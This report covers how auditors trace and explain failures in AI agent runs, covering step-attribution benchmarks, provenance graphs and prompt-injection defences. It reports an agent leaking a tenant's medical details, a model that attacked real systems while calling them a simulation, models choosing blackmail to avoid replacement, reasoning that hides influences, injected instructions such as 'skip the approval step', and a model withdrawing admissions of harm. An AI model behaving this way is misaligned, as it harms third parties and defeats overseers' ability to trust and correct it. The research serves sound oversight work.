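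The summaries were essential. When Qi and colleagues cut off long text instead, accuracy fell from 53% to 20% on customer-service runs and from 24% to 15% on coding runs. The same underlying model had scored 43% and 17% when they gave it only the log and asked which step went wrong. An elaborate procedure can therefore do worse than a simple question if it discards the evidence. Removing the stage that tracks what became of each error lowered accuracy less, to 46% and 16%.

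Qi and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to agents and let them retry the failed tasks. The average success rate rose from 78% to 89% with TrajDebug's diagnoses, and to 87% with diagnoses from a model that had only read the log. Part of both gains may come from the second attempt itself. The small difference between them suggests that an agent can often recover without knowing the exact step that went wrong, but an auditor who has to assign responsibility needs to know it.

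### Separating length from action space

To test TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues had annotators label 486 failed runs. Of these, 400 came from τ²-Bench, where agents serve airline and retail customers, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, where they work on large software projects. Three annotators labelled each run, and their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding.

The figure for coding is too favorable because it excludes runs on which the annotators disagreed completely. Of the 110 long coding runs they started with, the team dropped 24, more than a fifth, because three trained annotators had each chosen a different step. An auditor who reports a single critical step in such a run may be claiming more certainty than the log supports.

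The next table combines these runs with older sets that Qi and colleagues used. It shows how often seven models found the exact step by reading the whole log, and how often TrajDebug found it when running on Qwen3, one of the seven.

| Runs | What the agents did | Average steps | Seven models, range (average) | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | Answered research questions | 9 | 29–47% (40%) | 48% |
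| GAIA | Answered research questions | 29 | 20–35% (30%) | 39% |
| τ²-Bench | Served customers | 29 | 41.5–52.5% (46%) | 52.8% |
| Who&When, long | Browsed the web and read files | 52 | 12–28% (18%) | 22% |
| WebShop | Bought items in a simulated shop | 52 | 14–32% (22%) | 26% |
| ALFWorld | Did chores in a simulated household | 60 | 9–19% (13%) | 26% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Worked on software | 120 | 7–17% (14%) | 24.4% |

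TrajDebug averaged 34% over the seven sets, compared with 26% for Qwen3 alone. Its lead over the best single model was smaller. On τ²-Bench it found one more faulty step than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 400 runs, and on SWE-Bench Pro it found 21 in 86 runs, compared with 15 for the best models. On WebShop and the long Who&When runs, at least one model did better just by reading the log.

Accuracy generally falls as runs get longer, partly because a longer run has more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about 3.4% of the time in a 29-step run and 0.8% in a 120-step run. The seven models were right about 13 times as often as chance on τ²-Bench and 17 times as often on SWE-Bench Pro. Relative to chance, they did no worse on the long coding runs, but they still picked the wrong step in about six out of seven of them.

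A small action space evidently does not make the critical step much easier to find in a long run. ALFWorld agents have only a few types of action, such as picking things up and opening containers, and their runs are half as long as the coding runs, yet the models did about equally badly on both. The models also did worse on ALFWorld than on the long Who&When runs, which are slightly shorter than ALFWorld's and come from agents with a web browser.

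However, the models averaged 46% on τ²-Bench, where agents have a fixed set of customer-service tools, and 30% on GAIA, where they look for information in open sources, even though the runs are equally long. This is what one would expect if a larger action space made the faulty step harder to find.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the action space, because the tasks, the teams that labelled the runs, and the models that produced them also differ. Before labelling the τ²-Bench runs, the annotators saw suggestions from three of the models that were later tested, which may have raised the scores. The table gives fairly good evidence that length matters, but almost none about the separate effect of tools.

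Length also affected some models more than others. GLM-5.1 fell from 47% on τ²-Bench to 7% on SWE-Bench Pro, while Qwen3 fell from 43% to 17%. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) similarly found that nine reviewing models missed very different amounts of the available evidence, with no clear link to their general capability.

Given only the log and the fact that the run had failed, GPT-5.4 chose the same step as the annotators in 10% of the coding runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17%. When the models also had the full task specification and details of the failure, such as which software tests the run did not pass, these figures rose to 56% and 49%. The gains are large, though probably overstated, because the annotators had seen the suggestions the models made with the extra information.

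Auditors of real incidents often have this kind of information. Mr Hale identified the offending sentence in his complaint, so an auditor can search for the word "hospital" and find the draft at step 5. When nobody has complained, as with a run that a scanner picked out, the auditor's task is closer to the harder version of the test.

Stronger models than those in these studies are now available, and they may find the step that went wrong more often. Disagreement among annotators will remain a problem, because even a better model has no agreed answer to match when people disagree about which step it was.

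### Few tools but a lot to read

Liang and colleagues' research agents had only two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages, but these gave them access to an enormous number of data sources. The team collected 1,243 failed runs from eight models. The average run had 37 tool calls and 65,100 tokens. The tools returned 49,100 of those tokens, about three quarters, so most of what the auditor read came from the sources rather than from the agent's own reasoning or actions.

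An auditor can't safely skip the text the agent read, because many of the agent's mistakes can't be recognised without it. In 23% of the failures, the agent had never looked for the decisive evidence, but in most of the others it had mishandled what it found, for example by settling on the wrong candidate, ignoring a condition in the question or trusting a page it had not checked. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved.

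When the evidence first appears in a tool's result, Liang and colleagues place the critical step at the call if the call itself was a mistake, and otherwise at the agent's first misuse of the result. By the same rule, the critical step in the office run is step 5, where the agent wrongly passed on the medical note, because looking up the tenant's record was reasonable.

Agents that made more tool calls were less likely to fail for lack of evidence, with a correlation of −0.88 across the eight models. More of their failures came from mishandling candidates or ignoring conditions. Ignored conditions typically appeared 84% of the way through a run, compared with 40% for gaps in the search. An auditor may therefore have to read more of a thorough agent's run before reaching its mistakes.

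The team's own method, also called SearchAuditor, has a model read each run in three ways: with no set procedure, backwards from the conditions in the question, and forward through the agent's decisions. The model then compares the three reports with passages from the log and makes a final choice, which can follow a minority report if the evidence supports it.

With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor found the exact step in 45% of runs, compared with 38% for a single reading of the whole log, but it used four times as many input tokens. In 59% of runs, it chose a step within the range that the annotator considered acceptable, which averaged about four messages.

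These scores may be too optimistic for ordinary failures. Annotators discarded about a quarter of the failed runs, including those with no single critical step and those where the log lacked the decisive evidence. Only one person labelled each remaining run, so agreement between annotators could not be measured, and that person saw suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 before labelling.

Liang and colleagues also ran something close to the counterfactual test. They took 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6 on a new set of questions, kept each run up to the step that SearchAuditor had identified as the error, added its suggested correction and let the agent continue. The agent got 17% of the questions right, compared with 9% when it started again from scratch without advice and 4% when the diagnoses came from a single reading of the whole log.

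A poor diagnosis was worse than no diagnosis, probably because the agent continued from a run that had already gone wrong. Finding the right step was not enough either. When the researchers went back to the step SearchAuditor chose but told the agent only to reconsider its approach, the agent got 6% right.

### Judging long runs on a desktop computer

Agents that operate a desktop through its screen have one of the largest action spaces, because they can use any program a person could. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge long runs of this kind, using 1,373 cases with a median of 121 steps. The models were asked only whether a run had succeeded, not which step went wrong.

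People recorded all the runs, carrying out both tasks in each pair of similar instructions. The researchers then swapped the recordings to create failures. In one case the instructions are to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, colours it and exports the result. Everything after the wrong shape looks like competent work. When the researchers hid the instructions from one model, it called 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped recordings successful.

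On the 528 hardest cases, the best reviewer was GPT-5.5 working through Codex, which let it choose which screenshots to inspect. It rejected 90% of the failures and accepted 72% of the successes, an average of 81%, where guessing would give 50%. When it received the record in a single prompt, its average was 69%. Qwen 3.6 27B did better with a single prompt (78%) than with tools for inspecting the record (70%). Tools therefore don't always help a reviewer, although these comparisons also changed other parts of the set-up.

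The judges were worst at identifying unwanted side effects, where the requested work is complete but something harmful was also done. In one recording, the person finished a project-management task but also posted an unrequested update to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

The office agent made the same kind of mistake, so a reviewer who checks only whether the agent did what it was asked would pass the run. Lù and colleagues did not vary the action space, so their results don't show whether side effects become harder to spot as agents gain tools. The failures they studied also came from swapped instructions, so they don't include the loops, crashes and gradual drift that occur when agents fail on their own.

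### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

A reviewer may check that an agent called a sensible tool but overlook the values it passed. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls this "argument blindness". It would be most serious for shell calls, where the argument carries nearly all the information.

*trajectory-judge* offers some evidence on this from a simulated support desk with seven tools, where a correct run has about six steps. In one type of planted fault, the agent uses the wrong tool, looking up the order a second time when it should read the refund policy. In another, it uses the right tool but asks for the policy on a product code that doesn't exist.

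A model with 14 billion parameters caught all 50 faults of each type when told to check every step, and it raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. When told to judge only the final reply, it saw the same steps but caught just 32 of the 50 wrong arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The instructions therefore made a large difference, and the model was not especially bad at catching wrong arguments. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so size or prompting mattered too.

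Invented product codes are an easy test, however, because the lookup fails and the log contains an error message as well as the wrong value. If the agent had asked for the policy on a real but different product, the result would have looked normal. The same would be true if the office agent had emailed another Mr Hale from the firm's mailbox. Reviewers probably miss more of these mistakes than the experiment suggests.

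The 14-billion-parameter model was also poor at classifying the errors it found. When it checked every step, it labelled 35 of the 50 wrong arguments as wrong tools. A company relying on such labels might redesign its tool set when the real problem was the values its agent entered.

The model was much better at finding the step. For five of the six types of fault, it named the exact step every time it detected the fault, 209 times in all. Far stronger models named the exact step in only about one in seven of the 120-step coding runs. Length can't explain the whole difference, because the model's task was also easier in another way: each faulty run contained a single planted fault and no other errors that could be mistaken for it.

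In the remaining type, the agent stopped before finishing its work, so the fault was an action it never took. The model often detected this, but in 34 cases it named a step that wasn't in the log. Omissions are a problem for any method that looks for a critical step. If the office agent's real mistake was not asking the employee whether to mention the hospital, the auditor has to decide when the agent should have asked, and several answers would be defensible.

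## Tracing where an action's inputs came from

Before the office agent wrote the sentence about the hospital at step 5, it had read a customer record, a guidance page, the courier's reply and two old emails. Any of these could have shaped the draft. To establish the email's provenance, an auditor has to work out which of them did.

### The office run as a graph

Researchers usually represent provenance as a graph. In an agent's graph, the nodes are sources (such as the customer database), values (such as an order number), tool calls, and effects (such as the email's arrival in Mr Hale's inbox). Each link runs from one node to a later node that depended on it. The table lists the links that a careful reader of the office run might draw between its steps.

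| From | To | What passed between them | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, customer record | Step 3, courier query | The order number | The same number in both |
| Step 1, customer record | Step 5, draft | The hospital treatment | The same fact, reworded |
| Step 2, guidance page | Step 5, draft | Perhaps the idea of mentioning it | None |
| Step 3, courier's reply | Step 5, draft | The delivery time | The same day and hours |
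| Step 4, mailbox | Step 7, sending | Mr Hale's address | The same address in both |
| Step 5, draft | Step 6, reopening | The saved draft | The same text |
| Step 5, draft | Step 7, sending | The body of the email | The same text |
| Step 7, sending | Step 8, final message | The news that the email had gone | The message fits the result |

Inputs also came from the employee's request, which supplied the property's address for the search at step 1 and Mr Hale's name for the search at step 4.

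*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) borrows three kinds of provenance from database research. Where-provenance is the place a value originated, which for the fact about the hospital is the tenant's record. Why-provenance is the set of source records needed to justify a value. Justifying the agent's whole sentence takes two records, because the note mentions only Thursday mornings and the courier's reply shows that the delivery is on a Thursday morning. How-provenance is the series of transformations that produced the value, and here the agent combined and reworded the two records.

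The same paper proposes checking whether each part of an action traces back to an appropriate part of the context. An argument the agent invented would have no such source, so the check would catch an email to an address that appears nowhere in the run. It would miss the sentence about the hospital, which came from a real record, unless someone had already decided that medical notes are not an appropriate source for emails to outsiders.

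### Dependency explosion

Investigators of computer break-ins had to trace inputs long before AI agents existed. They often work from logs of system calls, which show which connections a browser read from and which files it wrote, but not which connection led to which file. To avoid missing the real cause, their software treats every input to a program as a possible cause of everything the program did afterwards. As *ProTracer* (2016) points out, this produces so many false links that the true cause is hard to find. This problem, known as dependency explosion, is worst for long-running programs.

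*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives the example of a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. The user clicked a link in one of the emails to a malicious page, and the browser downloaded a program that gave the attacker access to the computer. An investigator who later found this program could see from the system-call log that the browser had written the file, but the log linked the browser to 225 connections, only one of which was the source of the file.

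Timestamps didn't help, because the connection closest in time to when the browser wrote the file was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the malicious page and the file write. An earlier method, which split a program's activity at each network read, reduced the graph from 354 links to 145, but it also cut the path to the phishing email, so the investigator could not have reached the real cause.

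Long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that handles one request, click or message after another. Lee and colleagues found such a loop in all 94 programs they examined, and their system, BEEP, splits a program's activity into one unit per pass through the loop. BEEP links an output only to the inputs in its own unit and to any that reached it from other units through the program's memory, which BEEP also records. The graph shrank to 23 links and still contained the phishing email. Across three case studies, BEEP's graphs were on average 41 times smaller than those from the ordinary log.

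BEEP has to modify each program to record where its units begin and end. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by learning the characteristic sequence of system calls a program makes when a user opens a new tab or email. It found the responsible unit in all five test attacks, but it works only for programs that already keep such tasks separate, as Google Chrome does with websites.

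The same problem arises between machines. If an investigator joins two computers' graphs wherever the computers exchanged data, most of the links will be false. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) follows individual logon sessions instead, so an action on one machine leads back only to the session that started it.

*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) treated each program as a single unit and labelled data by how trustworthy and how confidential it was. It then searched only the parts of the graph where untrusted data could have served an attacker's aims. In one test, this reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130.

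### Why a language-model agent is a hard case

An agent also runs in a loop, but splitting its run at each pass does little to narrow down which inputs influenced an action. A browser handles each page largely independently of the others, whereas an agent's model receives the whole growing prompt every time it chooses a step. When the office agent decided to send the email at step 7, its context still held the tenant's record, the guidance page and the courier's reply. The assumption that every earlier input may have mattered is crude for a browser, but it fairly describes which inputs could have influenced a language model.

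Labels spread too far for the same reason. By default, SLEUTH gives an output the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among its inputs. Applied to the office agent's context, this rule would mark everything written after step 1 as private, including the harmless message to the employee at step 8. If the agent had read one untrusted web page, every later action would count as untrusted.

Suppose each step has one output, and each output could influence every later step. A run of *T* steps then has *T*(*T* − 1)/2 possible links:

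| Steps | Possible links |
|---|---|
| 8 (the office run) | 28 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 120 | 7,140 |
| 1,881 (the number of actions in one of Anthropic's incident runs) | 1,768,140 |

A run of 120 steps is six times as long as one of 20 but has about 38 times as many possible links.

Auditors rarely need to trace the inputs of every action. An auditor asking about the last action in a 120-step run has only 119 earlier steps to consider, so the work for a single question grows in proportion to the run's length. It grows much faster if the auditor also wants to know what route the information took. The office run has five steps between steps 1 and 7, and each could be on the route or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible routes. A 20-step run has 18 steps between the first and last, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144.

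An auditor has more possible links to trace when each step returns several items. If every step returns five items, such as five search results, and each could influence every later step, a 20-step run has 950 possible links and a 120-step run has 35,700. Doubling the items per step doubles the links, and doubling the steps roughly quadruples them.

These formulas don't include the number of tools available to the agent. Tools affect the count through what they add to the context: one shell command can print ten files, while a courier query returns a single delivery time. They also affect how easily an auditor can tell the real links from the merely possible ones.

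### Memory and helper agents

A separate run is the closest thing an agent has to BEEP's units. If the office agent starts each of its 400 daily requests with an empty context and takes eight steps per request, each request has 28 possible links, and a day's work has 11,200. If it handled all the requests in one continuous context of 3,200 steps, there would be about 5.1 million possible links.

A memory store that persists between runs weakens this separation. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) describe an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast to memory and copies it into a report three days later. The log of the second run begins with an ordinary memory lookup. To trace the forecast to its source, an auditor has to know which earlier run stored it. Any text that the earlier run had read could have shaped the stored note, so each memory entry needs a record of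 its origin.

Helper agents can reduce the number of possible links if each receives only what it needs. Suppose an agent and three helpers take 20 steps each. In one shared context, the 80 steps would have 3,160 possible links. With separate contexts, each agent's steps would have 190, and the three instructions to the helpers and their three replies would add six, for a total of 766.

This works only if the logs show which agent gave each helper its task and what text passed between them. An identifier for each delegated task could serve the same purpose for agents as the logon session does in HADES. Without one, the auditor may have to treat every agent active at the time as a possible source. The saving also disappears if the main agent passes its entire context to every helper.

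### How many links the logs show

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) turns a run's log into a graph with two layers. One records the order of the steps, which the log shows directly. The other records which steps depended on which, with each link graded by how it is known. Zhao counted the links visible in the logs of about 3,100 benchmark runs. The runs came from six collections of database, coding and web tasks, with median lengths of 22 to 122 steps.

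In the typical run, Zhao found 0.1% to 1.8% of the possible links, depending on the collection. At the top of that range, a 30-step run with 435 possible links would have about eight. An auditor could manage that many if those were the only links to check.

However, these counts probably miss many real dependencies. GRADE links two steps when, for example, both used the same file or web resource, or when one used an identifier that the other had produced. In one collection of customer-service runs, 18% had no links, although the agents presumably based some of their actions on what they read. The table for the office run has 8 of the 28 possible links, partly because a reader can recognise a reworded fact and suspect the influence of a guidance page.

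The rules also differ between collections. For files and web resources, GRADE links each use to the most recent earlier use of the same resource. By that rule, step 7 of the office run would depend on step 6, where the agent reopened the draft, rather than step 5, where it wrote the draft. In one of the database collections, GRADE links each important change to every earlier read, because the log doesn't show which one the agent used. Two graphs can therefore have different numbers of links just because their rules differ.

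Longer runs had more visible links as well as more possible ones, with a correlation of up to 0.96 between steps and links. Zhao did not vary the agents' tools, so the results don't show whether a larger action space adds further links.

Zhao also tested whether the links help predict which runs fail. Adding them to a simple model that used only the size of each run improved the AUC (the measure used earlier for policy checks) by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 in three collections, but did not improve it in the other three. Zhao then rewired the graphs so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. The rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones, with differences of at most 0.011. This contradicted the prediction Zhao had registered in advance.

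The model therefore seems to have gained little or nothing from the information about which particular steps were linked. The test was limited, since Zhao's rewiring of the graphs could not change two of the four features it used. It also provides little evidence about how useful the links are to an auditor, who wants to trace one email to its sources and would be badly misled by a rewired graph.

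### Recorded, inferred and self-reported links

How far an auditor can trust a link depends on where the link came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent provenance, distinguishes three main origins. The software that runs the agent records some links as they happen, such as which call produced a result. A person or a model infers others afterwards. The agent itself reports others, for example by citing a source for a statement.

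Wang and colleagues consider self-reported links the weakest, because an agent can cite a page that does not support its statement or omit one that influenced it. They treat the model's written reasoning the same way. A line such as "the guidance says to mention anything that affects access" would therefore be a clue to why the office agent mentioned the hospital, but not proof.

Wang and colleagues use "declared" for links the agent reports, while Zhao uses it for links that developers capture by adding more logging. An auditor should trust the second kind considerably more.

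### Recording links during the run

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) connects a model's activity to the rest of the workflow around it. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool and route the model's calls through a small wrapper. The software then records each tool's inputs and outputs, along with any prompts and responses involved, in a graph that follows W3C PROV, a general standard for describing how people and programs produce data.

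The team's example is a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer of the printed part, a simulation predicts the effects of different settings, and an agent chooses which settings to use. Each choice informs the next, so one bad decision could affect thousands of later layers. Souza and colleagues show how an engineer could take a surprising decision and retrieve the prompt behind it, trace it back to the sensor readings, or find everything that later depended on it.

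They demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printing project, whose live sensor connection was unfinished. They did not measure how accurate or complete the graphs were. Software records the links, so they should be reliable for tools that developers have marked, but any unmarked tool leaves a gap in the graph. The work of marking tools grows in proportion to their number.

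PROV-AGENT's main limitation is that it links a model's response only to the prompt as a whole. For the office run, it would show that the prompt behind the draft contained the tenant's record, the guidance page and the courier's reply, but not which of them led to the sentence about the hospital. The graph would trace data precisely between the tools, but dependency explosion would occur at the model call, the step the auditor cares about most.

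*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gets more detail by asking the agent. It adds two fields to each argument of a tool call. In one, the agent names the earlier calls, or the user's request, that the value came from. In the other, it reports whether it copied, derived or made up the value. *Agent-Sentry* removes these fields before the tool runs, so the tool works as usual.

At step 7 of the office run, the agent might report that it copied Mr Hale's address from step 4 and derived the body of the email from steps 1 and 3. This would give an auditor a short list of sources for each argument. Agent-Sentry partly checks these reports by searching the text of earlier results from untrusted sources for each value. It can therefore detect when an agent attributes an account number to the user but the number appears in a stranger's email. The search can't detect whether the agent left out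 a guidance page that influenced it without supplying any words.

Agent-Sentry is a live defence against prompt injection, not an audit tool. It compares each action's pattern of sources with earlier runs, checks sensitive values such as account numbers against a list of known ones, and sends any remaining doubtful cases to a language model. In Sequeira and Iqbal's test on 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, it let 96.4% of the harmless runs finish, blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks, and needed the language model for only 3.1% of its decisions. These results show that source records help catch attacks, but they don't measure how often the agents named the right sources.

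Agent-Sentry did worse with the GitHub and shopping agents, letting only about 92% to 94% of their harmless runs finish. Sequeira and Iqbal explain that these agents often have good reason to use values from outside content, such as product listings, so a legitimate action looks much like an injected one. This is some evidence that tracing gets harder when an agent depends on untrusted data sources, although the seven agents differed in other ways too.

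Agent-Sentry doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, because these involve no tool call. It may also miss a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. Its list of known values leaves out free text such as the body of an email, which is where the office agent disclosed the treatment.

It is also meant for agents with a specific job, whose normal behaviour it can learn from past runs. An agent with a shell would be a harder case, because a single argument can hold a whole program. A list of sources for that argument might include half the run without showing which source each part of the program came from.

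### Rebuilding links from the log

If nobody recorded the links during the run, an auditor has to reconstruct them. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) does this from ordinary logs, without any changes to the agent. The system first links an earlier result to a later call when the same identifier, such as a file name or web address, appears in both the result and the call's arguments. It then stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms or table columns, as candidate links. Finally, a language model proposes corrections to the graph, and the system rejects any that would make an earlier step depend on a later one.

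The graph records exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections separately, so an auditor can see how much each link relies on guesswork. In the office run, the exact matches would probably include the order number and Mr Hale's address. The word "hospital" might make the tenant's record a candidate source for the draft. The guidance page would be harder to link, because the draft repeats none of its distinctive wording.

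Wu and colleagues use a physics problem to illustrate such a graph. The agent's log is a flat sequence of calculations, but the graph shows that several independent quantities feed into one constant, which the agent then used in two further calculations. A reviewer who found an error in that constant could immediately see which results it affected.

To measure accuracy, the team marked the correct links in ten logs by hand and found 234, about 23 per log. They call their first results promising but have not published accuracy figures or tested the system on very long logs or large collections. Their system finds likely candidates first because, they say, asking a language model to infer every link from a full log does not scale.

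Cai and colleagues report more results for NeuroTaint, which also works from logs after the run. Somebody first labels the tools that can bring in untrusted text and those that can do damage, so every new tool adds a labelling decision. NeuroTaint then looks for paths between the two groups. It compares meanings as well as words, because agents often reword what they read. In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction to include a patient's details in a memo but rewrite them in polished language. No sentence carried over word for word, but NeuroTaint still connected the memo to the page.

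On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to risky tools, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that relies mainly on the path between tools. FIDES could flag the memo because the agent had read a web page and then written a report, but it would flag an ordinary research task for the same reason. Cai and colleagues built both NeuroTaint and the test scenarios. In everyday logs, where attacks are rarer, a larger share of NeuroTaint's alarms would be false.

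### Working back from a claim

An auditor who has only one statement to check may not need a graph of the whole run. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that links an agent's claims to the evidence behind them. This system is unrelated to the ledgers that let a company check many policies after reading a run once.

LEDGER copies an agent's log while the agent runs. It groups the raw entries into pieces of work, such as a command and its output, and those into phases, such as inspecting data or testing a result. It then adds several types of links, which record, for example, that a step produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start with the agent's final statement, follow the links backwards and open the original log entries at any point.

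Kim and colleagues tried it on two Codex sessions that used GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a function to a software library. It checked how similar functions handle missing data only after its first version had passed the tests, then added a safeguard and wrote another test. The graph shows which test covered which part of the code, even though the finished code looks like a single piece of work. In the other session, the reviewer could follow a claim about daily pollution levels back through a chart and a table to the original data.

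These examples show how the system works, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether its links are correct or whether reviewers work faster with it. A language model does the grouping and adds most of the links, and the team warns that the result may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They suggest building the graph several times for the same session to check whether it changes.

LEDGER identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so it would probably miss a file that a script opened if neither the command nor its output named it. Working back from claims can also miss problems. The office agent's claim at step 8 was true, so a reviewer who started there could trace it to the sent email and confirm it without noticing the sentence about the hospital.

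### Why a matching value does not show a cause

Most of these methods rely at some point on finding the same value in two places. A match shows that the agent had seen the value before using it, so the data could have flowed from one place to the other, but it doesn't prove that it did. If Mr Hale's address were also in the customer record, the address in the email would match two sources, and the agent might have used either. Common values such as "Thursday" can match by coincidence. Zhao therefore describes a visible link as evidence of shared access, "not proven reliance".

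Even when a match identifies the right source, it may not explain the decision. Mr Hale's address came from the mailbox, but the agent wrote to him because the employee had asked it to. The fact about the hospital came from the tenant's record, but that doesn't explain why the agent included it. The agent could have read the same record and written only the delivery time.

An input can also change what an agent does without any of the input's text appearing in the action. Cai and colleagues give the example of a poisoned search result that tells an agent to send its findings to an outside website before running any code. The agent then calls a different tool than it otherwise would have. They say such attacks leave no trace in the data, but in their example the attacker's web address appears in both the search result and the call. An instruction such as "skip the approval step" would be harder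 to trace, because the only sign of it would be a missing call.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influencing an action from justifying it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it. In the office run, the guidance page may have influenced the email, but whether it justified mentioning medical treatment depends on what the firm meant by its advice.

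Wang and colleagues argue that more detailed logging cannot establish what caused an action, because a log contains only what happened and a cause depends on what would have happened otherwise. They recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs, rather than on more detail. This seems right for the guidance page, which is already in the log in full. Their advice does not help an auditor whose log lacks the source altogether, for example because a script read a file without printing it.

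No one can yet say which of these systems traces agents best. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from sources to final action, and the published results measure different things, such as blocked attacks and predicted failures. Their survey may have missed some work because they found papers by following citations, and no second person independently checked their classifications.

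To find out whether the guidance page prompted the sentence about the hospital, the boiler firm's auditor would have to remove the page from the context and rerun the agent from step 5.

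## Explaining why an agent took an odd action

Suppose the auditor runs that test, and the agent mentions the hospital in 16 of 20 reruns with the guidance page and in 5 of 20 without it. The page would then explain much of the agent's behaviour, but not all of it, because the agent still mentions the hospital in a quarter of the reruns without the page.

This result explains the email by identifying an input that changed the agent's choice. The agent may also have given its own reason, for example by citing the page in its reasoning before it drafted the email. A third kind of explanation would describe the calculations inside the model that turned the prompt into that sentence.

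These explanations can conflict. The agent might cite the guidance page even though removing it changes nothing, or never mention the page even though removing it changes a lot.

Anthropic looked for all three kinds in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It read the models' written reasoning and asked follow-up questions to get the models' own accounts. It also reran the models from edited transcripts to find out which inputs mattered, and examined the models' internal activations.

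### The account Anthropic withdrew

In the 1,881-action run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository and got into a real company's database. Its prompt had wrongly described the simulation as offline.

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and published its first report a week later. The report described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning.

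In September, Anthropic withdrew this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After further tests, it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued its task. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The two accounts call for different fixes. If a false belief about the network had been the whole cause, disconnecting the test machines would have solved the problem. If the model would have carried on despite good evidence that its targets were real, Anthropic also has to change how it trains its models.

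### Reading the written reasoning

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning between tool calls, so an auditor can read what it wrote before each action. At one point, it wrote that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet. One action later, it wrote that going ahead on a real site would be unacceptable, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

To test whether the model could recognise such evidence at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It had described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and had not addressed whether the system was real in 27%.

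The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, while the original model was working on a task. That difference could explain why the original often ignored the question, but not why it so often reached the opposite conclusion. Something in the preceding context must have affected how it interpreted the evidence.

Written reasoning can also leave out an influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions along with clues to the user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

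All 15 models stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. The models were also less likely to state it when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they read a summary.

An agent with more data sources gets more of its information in these forms, so its reasoning may omit more of what influenced it. However, Gema and colleagues tested the opinions in a model's answer after a single tool call they had written themselves, not which tools the models chose.

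Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, but this did not reliably help. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

The opposite problem is a stated reason that has little effect on the action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone who threatens to replace them. The models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers regenerated the text from each sentence onwards 100 times. Removing the statements about survival barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. An auditor who relied on the survival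 statements would have misidentified the cause of the blackmail.

### Asking the model questions

An auditor can also cut off a transcript at a chosen step, insert a question as if someone had interrupted the run, and let the model answer. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems.

The answers depended heavily on when the model was asked. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, at about action 70, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible effect. By action 250, the share was about 15%. It fell to almost zero after the first context compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. An auditor who asked at only one point could have concluded that the model knew of the danger or that it did not.

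The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. The answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what the model believed.

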